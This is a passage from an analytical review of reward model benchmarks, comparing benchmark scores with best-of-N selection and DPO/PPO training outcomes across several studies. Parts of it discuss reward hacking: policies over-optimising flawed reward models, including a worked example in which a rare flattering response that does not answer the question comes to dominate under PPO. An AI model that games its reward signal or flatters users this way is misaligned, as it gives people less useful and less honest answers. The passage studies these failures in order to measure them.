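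The two RewardBenches agree much better, but even with a correlation of 0.90, some models can still change order in ways that matter. Two reward models built on a Tulu model and trained only on Skywork's data scored 88.3% and 87.1% on RewardBench. Two others, trained on both Tulu's and Skywork's data, scored 85.9% and 83.7%. The second pair scored higher on RewardBench 2, with 68.0% and 68.5% against the first pair's 67.1% and 65.8%. The differences on RewardBench 2 are small compared with the sampling error, so this is only weak evidence that the new benchmark corrects an advantage that Skywork's data gave on the old one.

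### Testing the same model before and after a change

Gehrmann criticises reward model benchmarks for neglecting calibration, meaning whether the size of a score can be trusted, although the Ties category partly accounts for the gaps between scores. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model remains confident after changes that should not affect which response is better.

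They use the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), to measure confidence before and after changing a prompt or its responses. Five kinds of change alter the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the responses, such as synonyms, extra length or a translation. This is again a paired comparison, but between two versions of the same item instead of two models.

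For each kind of change, Zang and colleagues calculate an effect size by dividing the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether the average drop is statistically significant, they repeatedly flip the signs of the individual drops at random. If the change had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as a rise, so random flips would often produce an average as large as the real one. The drop is significant if they rarely do.

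Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues therefore use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

In an audit of 26 reward models on RM-Bench, the chat results looked very different from a ranking by accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, but its confidence fell significantly under six of the ten changes. Translating the responses had the largest effect, with an average drop of 0.55 standard deviations. None of the changes significantly lowered the confidence of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores 75.8. Across all the models, confidence was much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

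A reward model can have no significant drops in confidence and still perform poorly. Starling-RM-34B also had none, but it scores well below chance on some of RewardBench's trick pairs. A model that is never very confident has little room to drop. Even when a model's confidence does drop, it may still pick the same response, as it does when confidence falls from 95% to 80%.

Counting significant results exaggerates some differences too. A later version of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had an effect of 0.192 that was not significant, while the V2 model had a smaller effect of 0.171 that was. This is probably because the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is easier to pass when a model's other tests are significant. Effect sizes are therefore a better basis for comparing models than the number of significant drops.

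Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, in normal conditions and with the same kinds of changes added. Reward models with larger drops in confidence produced policies that degraded more under the changes, with a rank correlation of −0.881. But they had picked five low-risk models, five high-risk models and none in between. As with the three deliberately bad models, including extremes makes a correlation look stronger than it would be among the models a developer is likely to choose between.

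## How well benchmark scores predict best-of-N selection

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest use of reward models for checking a benchmark's ranking of them. The language model stays fixed, so researchers can store one set of responses and use each reward model to select from it.

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-N results for 113 reward models. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (code), IFEval (checkable instructions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), PopQA (short factual questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat). Each reward model scored all 16 responses, and the researchers graded the highest-scoring one as the language model's answer. The average result over the seven evaluations had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Shared prompts are unlikely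 to explain the correlation, because the benchmark's builders had checked its prompts against widely used evaluations.

### What each category predicts

Factuality had the highest correlation with the average result. The mathematics category predicted GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well, so it seems to measure something that also helps with code. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of any evaluation that tests those skills. IFEval and PopQA were the hardest evaluations to predict. Their results also correlated less with results on the rest, so any general score would probably predict them less well.

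Two reward models from the same experiments show how the average can mislead. Both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, but one was trained on Tulu's preference data and the other on Skywork's.

| | Tulu's data | Skywork's data |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 70.3 | 62.9 |
| Precise IF | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Safety | 78.7 | 88.0 |
| Focus | 59.8 | 93.7 |
| Ties | 51.7 | 57.5 |
| RewardBench 2 average | 60.0 | 66.7 |
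| Best-of-16 average | 53.6 | 50.0 |

The Skywork-trained model leads by 6.7 points on the benchmark, 5.7 of which come from Focus, but the model does worse at best-of-16 selection. Tulu probably generated few responses that answered a different question, so the ability Focus measures rarely mattered. None of the seven evaluations tests refusals. A developer with similar tasks would have chosen better by comparing Factuality scores. The Skywork-trained model might still be the better choice for a chatbot that has to refuse harmful requests.

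### A weak generator and a wide range of models

Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models as generators, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but set them aside because too many of the 16 responses were correct. If 15 of 16 are right, a random choice is correct 94% of the time, and a perfect reward model can add only 6 percentage points. With these generators, results on the different evaluations also no longer correlated with one another.

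A weak generator is a sensible choice for measuring differences between reward models, but the 0.87 figure was therefore measured under favourable conditions. When the language model already does well on a task, the choice of reward model matters less, so there is less variation for a benchmark score to predict. Harder tasks should restore that variation, though the experiment did not test this.

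The wide range of RewardBench 2 scores among the 113 models also raises the figure, as the deliberately bad models did for the correlations between benchmarks. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, then among models whose scores spread only k times as widely, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

A correlation of 0.87 would fall to 0.66 if the spread of the models' benchmark scores were halved, and to 0.51 if it were cut to a third. Other studies also choose models whose scores vary, including *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which compares benchmark rankings with best-of-16 results for 20 reward models. Choosing varied models makes a relationship easier to detect, but the correlation will usually be higher than among the few models on a developer's shortlist.

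### The correlation among competent models

The appendix of the RewardBench 2 paper lists best-of-16 results for the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues also used in PPO. Across all 17, the correlation between these results and RewardBench 2 scores is 0.91, but this includes the three deliberately bad models described earlier. The correlations below are calculated from the appendix scores and do not appear in the paper. The first column covers the nine competent models built on a Tulu model and trained on data that included Tulu's, so they most closely match the language model that wrote the responses. The last column adds the other five competent models.

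| Benchmark | Nine matched models | Without the outlier | All 14 competent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| PPE, correctness half | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| RewardBench | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| RM-Bench | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

The outlier, a model trained for three passes at a high learning rate, came last of the nine on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16. Removing it halves the RewardBench 2 correlation. Nine models are also too few to estimate either correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could lie between about 0.1 and 0.9 for RewardBench 2, and between about 0.6 and nearly 1 for human votes. These ranges overlap, and the real uncertainty is larger because the models are closely related.

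Still, agreement with human votes comes first in every column. This is surprising because most of the seven evaluations have checkable answers, which a test with correctness labels might be expected to predict better. The deliberately bad model fits the same pattern. It agreed with the votes about as often as the good models did, and its best-of-16 result (49.8) was slightly better than that of a model that scored 24 points higher on RewardBench 2 (49.2).

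The correctness half of PPE predicts well across the 14 models, but it takes questions from MATH and IFEval, two of the seven evaluations, which gives it an advantage over the votes and RewardBench 2. The original RewardBench also shares prompts with several of the evaluations and still predicts poorly, so overlap does not guarantee a high correlation.

### When more responses lead to worse choices

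All these results come from choosing among 16 responses, and the best reward model at 16 may not be the best at 100. As described earlier, many reward models chose worse responses from larger sets on the programming questions in MBPP-Plus.

Frick and colleagues plot such results as best-of-K curves, where K is the number of responses the reward model chooses from, and compare each curve with that of a perfect selector. They also summarize each curve with a few numbers, including its highest point and its value at K = 32. If the value at K = 32 is below the highest point, the reward model chose better from a smaller set.

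Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why ordinary accuracy can miss the problem. Let u be the share of a language model's possible responses that the reward model scores below a given one, so that u = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1%. Let Q(u) be the average quality of the responses at that position. The average quality of the response chosen from N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du.

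The factor N · uᴺ⁻¹ describes how often the winner comes from position u. As N grows, the winner tends to come from nearer the top of the range. With 4 responses, it comes from the top 1% about 4% of the time. This rises to 15% with 16 responses and 47% with 64.

Suppose that half of the responses below the 90th percentile of reward model scores are correct, and 80% of those between the 90th and 99th percentiles are. In the top 1%, only 20% are correct, because most of these responses score highly due to a mistake in the reward model.

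| Responses to choose from | Chosen response is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 16 | 66% |
| 64 | 52% |
| 256 | 25% |

This reward model looks useful at N = 16, but at N = 64 it is no better than taking the first response, and at N = 256 it is worse. Accuracy on pairs would hardly reveal this problem, because a random pair of responses includes one from the top 1% only about 2% of the time.

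Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes performance rising and then falling as a common trend in best-of-N sampling. Gui and colleagues re-analysed PPE's stored responses for 65 combinations of task and reward model and found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and tested four reward models on them. Performance did not clearly decline with any of the four when the reward model saw both the question and the answer. When they hid the MATH questions, performance with one of the four peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by N = 256.

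The two accounts may differ because they cover different tasks and reward models, and because Gui and colleagues count a fall only if it is statistically clear. They also warn that a curve still rising at 32 may turn down later, since no stored set can show what happens beyond its own size. Ordinary accuracy was of some use here too. It was about as good at predicting where a limit on N would help as their own measure, which checks whether the highest-scored responses are better than average.

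*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the selected response changes direction at most once as N grows. A developer with some labelled responses could then raise N until the results stop improving. The possible decline is a reason to tune N rather than abandon best-of-N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that if the language model and reward model meet minimal standards, properly tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats a comparison response.

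### Benchmarks built for one kind of use

If categories predict related tasks best, a benchmark made for one use should predict that use better than a general benchmark does. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is such a benchmark for counselling conversations that run over six sessions. The chosen response in each pair comes from the source case, and language models wrote the rejected ones with instructions to include subtle faults, such as not listening to the client. In a sample of 200 pairs, three licensed practitioners preferred the chosen response 86%, 92% and 94% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that benchmark scores correlate positively with the quality of counselling responses selected by best-of-N, which is a useful check because the faults in the test were planted.

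*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences. It uses 2,830 questions from the LaMP-QA dataset, each from a different user. For each question, the dataset includes the user's earlier posts and a list of about five points the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses, with instructions to cover those points in the chosen one and avoid them in the rejected one.

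Five annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the user's own points, the chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 in the three subject areas and the rejected ones about 1.5. The chosen responses also scored higher for helpfulness, averaging 4.9 to 5.0 against 4.3 to 4.6, so Ma and colleagues' claim that the two are equally good in general is only roughly true. In the printed example, a bored doctoral student asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen response recommends an open conversation, while the rejected one suggests changing the research and never answers the question. Most readers would prefer the chosen response without knowing anything about the student.

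The main test does not give reward models the user's earlier posts, because most have not learned to use such information. Their scores therefore largely reflect how closely a user's wishes match what people generally like. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject, compared with 50% for guessing. When also given the list of points, it reached 98% to 99%. Adding the raw posts made reward models less accurate, but using a separate model to turn the posts into a list of likely wishes restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original score.

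To test whether the benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness, Ma and colleagues used six ordinary reward models to choose among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. They also used each reward model to train that language model with PPO. A larger Qwen model graded the results against the users' points. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each benchmark's ranking of the reward models and these results. The other two benchmarks are personalised sets drawn from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a collection of individuals' feedback on chatbots.

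| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalised | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalised | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Personalized RewardBench comes first, but its correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 are low. With only six models, a random order would reach at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 a quarter of the time. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected internlm2-1_8b-reward first because it had the lowest accuracy, but it came second in both best-of-16 and PPO.

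Ma and colleagues emphasise a different measure, NDCG, which gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. Their benchmark scores 0.92 on it for best-of-16, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for the other benchmarks. But with six models and their formula, a random ranking averages 0.70, and one that puts the best model first and the other five in random order averages 0.94. The high score therefore comes from identifying one model, internlm2-7b-reward, as the best, which a random guess would do one time in six.

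The paper defends the rankings on the grounds that each accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs per subject. That limits the error in each model's score, but the sample is still only six models. The paper also gives a second set of average accuracies for the same models, and some differ from the first by more than six points, enough to move one model from second place to fourth.

The PPO results are even harder to interpret. Two of the six trained models scored below the untrained one on average. The policy trained with one reward model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society, compared with about 0.15 and 0.14 for the untrained model. The researchers had switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have contributed to these results.

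The comparison also favours the new benchmark because the benchmark uses the same questions and lists of wishes as the evaluation it is supposed to predict. The grader agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but one response in each pair was written to miss the user's points, which makes the pairs easier to judge than 16 poor responses from a very small model. Ma and colleagues did not include RewardBench 2 or PPE's human votes in the comparison, so their results do not show whether a personalised test would predict these outcomes better than a general one.

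## How well benchmark scores predict the result of training

Training is a harder test of a reward model than best-of-N sampling because the language model changes in response to the scores. Two experiments closely compare benchmark scores with training results. Frick and colleagues trained chatbots with DPO and had people vote on them. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO and graded them on standard evaluations.

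### Nine reward models put to a vote

Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to choose preference pairs from the same 128,000 responses, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of pairs. Of the 8,000 prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH. The training settings and the random draw that set the rank of each rejected response were the same every time, so the choice of reward model was the only planned difference between the nine policies.

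The nine policies then competed in blind votes on Chatbot Arena with one another and with three unaltered Llama models. (The paper gives 6,120 as the number of voters both for these 12,190 votes and for the benchmark's own 16,038, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error.)

Frick and colleagues converted the votes into Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry model. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. The table lists these scores beside each reward model's accuracy on the two halves of PPE.

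| Reward model used for DPO | Arena score of the policy | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 61% |
| None (unaltered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 1178 | | |
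| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 61% |

Four of the nine policies scored no higher than the model they started from. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so training probably neither improved nor worsened those four. ArmoRM's gain of 11 points is also uncertain. The other four reward models clearly helped, but the gains were modest. The largest, 38 points, means people would prefer the trained policy to the original about 55% of the time.

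Some of that gain came from style, but most of it remained after Frick and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and Markdown formatting. The best policy's lead over the original fell from 38 points to 32. A statistical adjustment like this may not fully separate style from content.

### What predicted the votes

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The two Skywork models and Nemotron had some of the highest RewardBench scores at the time, between 92% and 94%, but the policies trained with them all scored slightly below the unaltered model. Frick and colleagues picked the nine reward models from popular ones that did well on RewardBench, so the experiment tested only whether the benchmark could rank models near its top, not whether it could tell good reward models from bad ones.

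Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, with a reported Pearson correlation of 0.77. The overall accuracies and Arena scores in the table give a slightly lower correlation, 0.71. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95.

Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene models, which lead both in accuracy on the votes and in the final result. Without them, it falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Accuracy on the MATH pairs from PPE's correctness half, calculated in the same way, correlates with the final result at 0.75 across all nine models and at 0.58 without the Athene models. The lead of human votes over every other measure is therefore fragile, although seven models are too few to establish either of the lower figures or to show that MATH accuracy is the better predictor.

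Frick and colleagues also compared many ways of scoring a reward model. Their main results cover seven measures in each of seven categories of human votes and five measures on each of five correctness benchmarks. This makes 74 correlations from the same nine policies, so the highest will partly reflect luck.

Measures of how well a reward model ranks 20 chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the result of training, and this difference from the other measures is large enough to take seriously. A reward model's errors on individual pairs can cancel out in the ranking, but in DPO every wrongly labelled pair trains the model to favour the wrong response. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the chatbots best of the nine reward models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but was the least accurate on individual votes.

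Frick and colleagues found the strongest correlation, 0.80, when they gave most weight to a reward model's weakest categories. They first rescaled the accuracies in each category, such as coding or hard prompts, to give every category the same average and spread. Then they took a low quantile of each reward model's category scores, which is close to its worst score, instead of the mean. They suggest that this works because a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training. The explanation is plausible, but with nine models, an increase from 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to support it. Nearly all their measures improved in the same way, which is better evidence, though they all use the same votes.

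### Limits of the DPO experiment

The experiment's design favours human votes as a predictor. The benchmark's votes came from Chatbot Arena, most of the training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 Arena conversations, and Arena users judged the trained policies. A reward model that has learned what these users like should therefore do well at every stage. The experiment is direct evidence for a developer who wants a policy that Arena users prefer, but not for a developer of a medical assistant.

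Four of the paper's nine authors also worked on the Athene models, which came first and second. The voting was blind, so this could not have affected individual votes. But the team that designed the test knew what Athene did well, and the correlation depends heavily on those two models.

The benchmark would not have predicted the results even for models from the same developer. InternLM2-7B-Reward produced a policy 31 points above the one from the much larger InternLM2-20B-Reward, although the larger model was more accurate on the correctness pairs (63% to 60%) and only one point less accurate on the votes. Either something other than accuracy affected the result, or accuracy on these test responses was a poor guide to accuracy on the responses used for training.

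Frick and colleagues trained only one language model, and only with DPO, so the reward model never scored the policy's responses after training had begun to change it. They warn that the measures that predicted the result poorly here, such as how far performance falls when a reward model chooses from more responses, may matter more in PPO.

### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues started every PPO run from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations before PPO. They took the prompts from the preference dataset that Ai2 had used for Tulu. For comparison, Tulu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 trained on the same preferences, averaged 60.3.

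The experiment used 17 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. All of them used the same tokenizer as the policy, because PPO is complicated to set up otherwise. This restricted the choice to reward models built on Llama or its descendant Tulu.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, training data include Tulu's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
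| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork's data only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Deliberately bad, with swapped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row have the same starting model and training prompts as the policy. Their RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored 55.5, the second-lowest score of the nine. The reward model with the lowest score, 49.8, produced a better policy (60.2) than the one with the highest score (59.8).

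The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 but barely improved the policy. PPO improved it by 0.4 points with the top scorer and by at least 5.4 points with each of the nine matched reward models.

### One experiment, opposite correlations

A benchmark's apparent correlation with training results depends on how these groups are combined. The table gives Pearson correlations calculated from the scores Malik and colleagues publish for each model.

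| Benchmark | All 17 | Without the three bad models | Nine matched models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| PPE, correctness half | 0.78 | −0.72 | −0.44 |

Every benchmark seems to predict the result of training well across all 17 reward models, but mostly because of the worst one, which scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Leaving out that model reduces the RewardBench 2 correlation from 0.72 to 0.21.

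Without the three bad models, the correlations turn strongly negative. This mostly reflects a difference between groups, because the reward models built on Llama have the highest benchmark scores and the worst training results. It does not mean that a better benchmark score makes training worse.

Within the matched group, where a developer would most want guidance, none of the correlations can be distinguished from zero. For RewardBench 2, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5. Best-of-16 results have a correlation of −0.11 with the PPO results in this group, even though they measure how well each reward model picks among responses written by the language model that PPO starts from.

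The differences between the nine policies' scores may be mostly noise. Two of the nine reward models, mentioned earlier, share all their listed training settings, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two thirds as large as the range across all nine. If so, even a perfect benchmark would have a low correlation with the scores.

Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO "quickly saturates" once a reward model is reasonably good. They note that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) also found similar PPO results from reward models with different accuracies. The saturation may depend on the evaluations. Most of those used for Tulu have checkable answers, and PPO may not be able to improve those skills much further with any reward model. Frick and colleagues found clear differences when people compared whole responses. Nobody compared the nine PPO policies this way, so a difference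 in tone or helpfulness could have gone unnoticed.

Malik and colleagues also narrow the differences between reward models by reporting the best checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the policy) for each one over several settings. A run that reached 60 and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed at 60. This is a fair way to measure what a careful developer could get from a reward model, but it hides how easy each one was to use. A developer without a good set of evaluations might not know when to stop training.

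The benchmark was still useful for rejecting the worst reward models. The three worst scored 41.4 or less, and none of their policies scored above 56.4. The experiment did not include a reward model that scored around 40 because it had too little training data, and such a model might behave differently from one trained on swapped labels.

### The effect of a shared starting model

The experiment includes a fairly clean test of the starting model's effect, because one reward model built on Llama has the same training data, learning rate and number of passes as the two near-copies built on Tulu.

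| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (first copy) | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (second copy) | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The reward model built on Llama scores higher on the benchmark than the one built on Tulu and is slightly better at choosing among 16 responses, but the policy trained with it scores 3 to 4 points lower. The gap is larger with both Tulu's and Skywork's training data: policies trained with two reward models built on Llama scored 54.5 and 55.8, compared with 60.4 for one built on Tulu with the same settings.

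The training data have a smaller effect. A reward model built on Tulu but trained on Skywork's data gave 58.5, which is 1 to 2 points below the two near-copies in the table. Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to Skywork's prompts, which differ from those used in PPO, so the reward model had to score responses to unfamiliar kinds of request.

The size of the first effect is surprising because both starting models come from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in the later training that turned them into assistants. In the best-of-16 test, the Llama-based reward model chose among the starting policy's responses better than the Tulu-based ones did. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a reward model built on Llama can't judge text written by Tulu. The problem must come from something best-of-16 does not test, such as the size of the scores or the responses that the policy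 wrote later in training.

Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. This makes a badly chosen penalty a less likely cause, though they tested only two values.

All 17 runs trained the same policy, so the reward models built on Llama may have some fault unrelated to the mismatch. Training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model would test this. If the results depend on a shared starting model, the reward models built on Llama should then do better than the others.

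The DPO experiment shows no such pattern. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was built on the same model as the policy but ended level with the unaltered model, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, finished third. These reward models differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a shared starting model is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results when the responses are fixed in advance.

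Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the finished model, and to train a new reward model from their own language model using the data and settings that worked well on the benchmark. Their results support starting from the developer's own model, which avoided a large loss, but a better recipe brought no visible gain. The three matched reward models trained on both datasets scored 64.9 to 68.5 on the benchmark, and training with them gave results of 59.8 to 60.4, about the same as with the reward models trained on Tulu's data alone.

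### Responses the test never contained

PPO moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of response that were too rare to appear in the benchmark.

The formula for the best possible policy, introduced in connection with the Ties category, shows how quickly a rare response can take over. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the starting model flatters the user without answering the question. The reward model gives a normal good response 2.0 and this one 3.0. At the optimum, training multiplies the share of the flattering response, relative to the good one, by

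exp((3.0 − 2.0) / β).

With β at 0.5, the factor is about 7, and the flattering response still makes up fewer than one in a thousand responses. With β at 0.05, the value in the PPO experiment, the factor is 485 million. The flattering response would then outnumber good ones by nearly 50,000 to 1, though real training stops well before reaching that ratio.

A test with 7,500 responses drawn from the starting model would contain, on average, fewer than one such response. The reward model's accuracy would be almost the same with or without the flaw.

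Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Xueru Wen, Jie Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Wen and colleagues argue that accuracy does not fully capture how far a reward model can be over-optimised.

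This account fits the mismatched PPO runs, where reward models that scored the early responses accurately led to poor final results. It also fits the milder outcome with DPO, where the policy could not search for new responses that exploit the reward model. But Malik and colleagues did not report how accurately each reward model scored the later responses, which would test the account directly. Researchers could do this by saving responses from several points in a PPO run, having people or programs label them, and checking whether accuracy falls faster for mismatched reward models.

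### Scores that are too close together

A reward model that orders every pair correctly can still train a policy poorly if it gives good and bad responses nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that the result of training depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores across the policy's own responses to the same prompt.

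A simple case shows why. Suppose a policy gives a good response with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and the reward model scores them r_good and r_bad. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the policy in the direction that raises the expected score. The rate at which the expected score rises, as the log-odds of the good response increase, is

p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad).

If p is 0.5 and the scores differ by 1.0, the rate is 0.25. If they differ by 0.1, the rate is 0.025, so the training signal for the policy is one tenth as strong, even though accuracy is the same in both cases.

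A less accurate reward model can therefore train a policy faster. For example, one reward model might rank 98% of pairs correctly with a typical gap of 0.1 between the two responses' scores, while another ranks 80% correctly with a typical gap of 1.0. If each model's gap is as large when it is wrong as when it is right, the average push towards the better response is proportional to (0.98 − 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.096 for the first model and (0.80 − 0.20) × 1.0 = 0.60 for the second, which is about six times as large.

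If a reward model's scores are uniformly too close together, the developer can correct for this by lowering the penalty β, because dividing β by ten has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying every score by ten. Rescaling does not help when the gaps between scores are wide on some prompts and narrow on others. Training then concentrates on the prompts with wide gaps, whether or not those are the ones where the policy needs to improve.

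The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. This is a second possible explanation for the poor results of the reward models built on Llama. A reward model with tiny gaps between its scores could do well at best-of-16 and still train a policy slowly. The repeat with a lower β is slight evidence against this explanation, because reducing β from 0.05 to 0.0325 is equivalent to widening every gap by about half, and the results did not recover. Measuring the variance of each reward model's scores on the policy's responses would settle the question with much less compute than another PPO run.

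Of the benchmarks discussed here, only RewardBench 2 counts the size of the gaps between a model's rewards in its score, through the Ties category. However, a reward model's gaps on a Ties prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" may poorly predict its gaps on a policy's long responses.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Researchers can inspect a generative reward model's written explanations as well as its accuracy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. They used each to train the language model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on prompts from Chatbot Arena.

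The two were almost equally accurate. They scored 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's human votes. Lai and colleagues split each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs and left out Ties, so guessing would score 50% and the RewardBench 2 results are not comparable with the leaderboard. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but on independent evaluations the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got sharply worse with RRM-32B.

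Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call spurious correctness, a correct verdict with an unsound justification. In their example, a user feels terrible after freezing during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. A generative reward model correctly prefers the first response, but its justification is that the list is easier to scan, so a policy trained with it would learn to write lists.

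Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for every pair. For HelpSteer3, it combined the human annotators' comments. RewardBench 2 and the PPE votes have no such comments, so Gemini 3 Pro received the correct label and justified it. It then extracted the decisive points from each reference and checked whether the reward model's explanation mentioned them.

Lai and colleagues' fidelity score counts a pair only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. RRM-32B gave the right verdict on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but 59% of those verdicts had the wrong reasons, so its fidelity score is 30.6% (0.747 × 0.41). Qwen3-14B gave the wrong reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and its score is 44.5%.

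### A remedy based on reasons

Lai and colleagues then trained generative reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in two ways. One method rewarded every correct verdict. The other, R-Align, rewarded a correct verdict only if the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B judged that the explanation matched the reference. They used each of these reward models, and the two original Qwen models, to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The table gives each policy's average score on eight evaluations. The average before training was 53.9.

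| Reward model | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 pairs | Fidelity score, same pairs | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 62.4% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2% | 66.1% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 89.8% | 70.3% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 70.2% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 62.5% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 92.0% | 78.5% | 61.7 |

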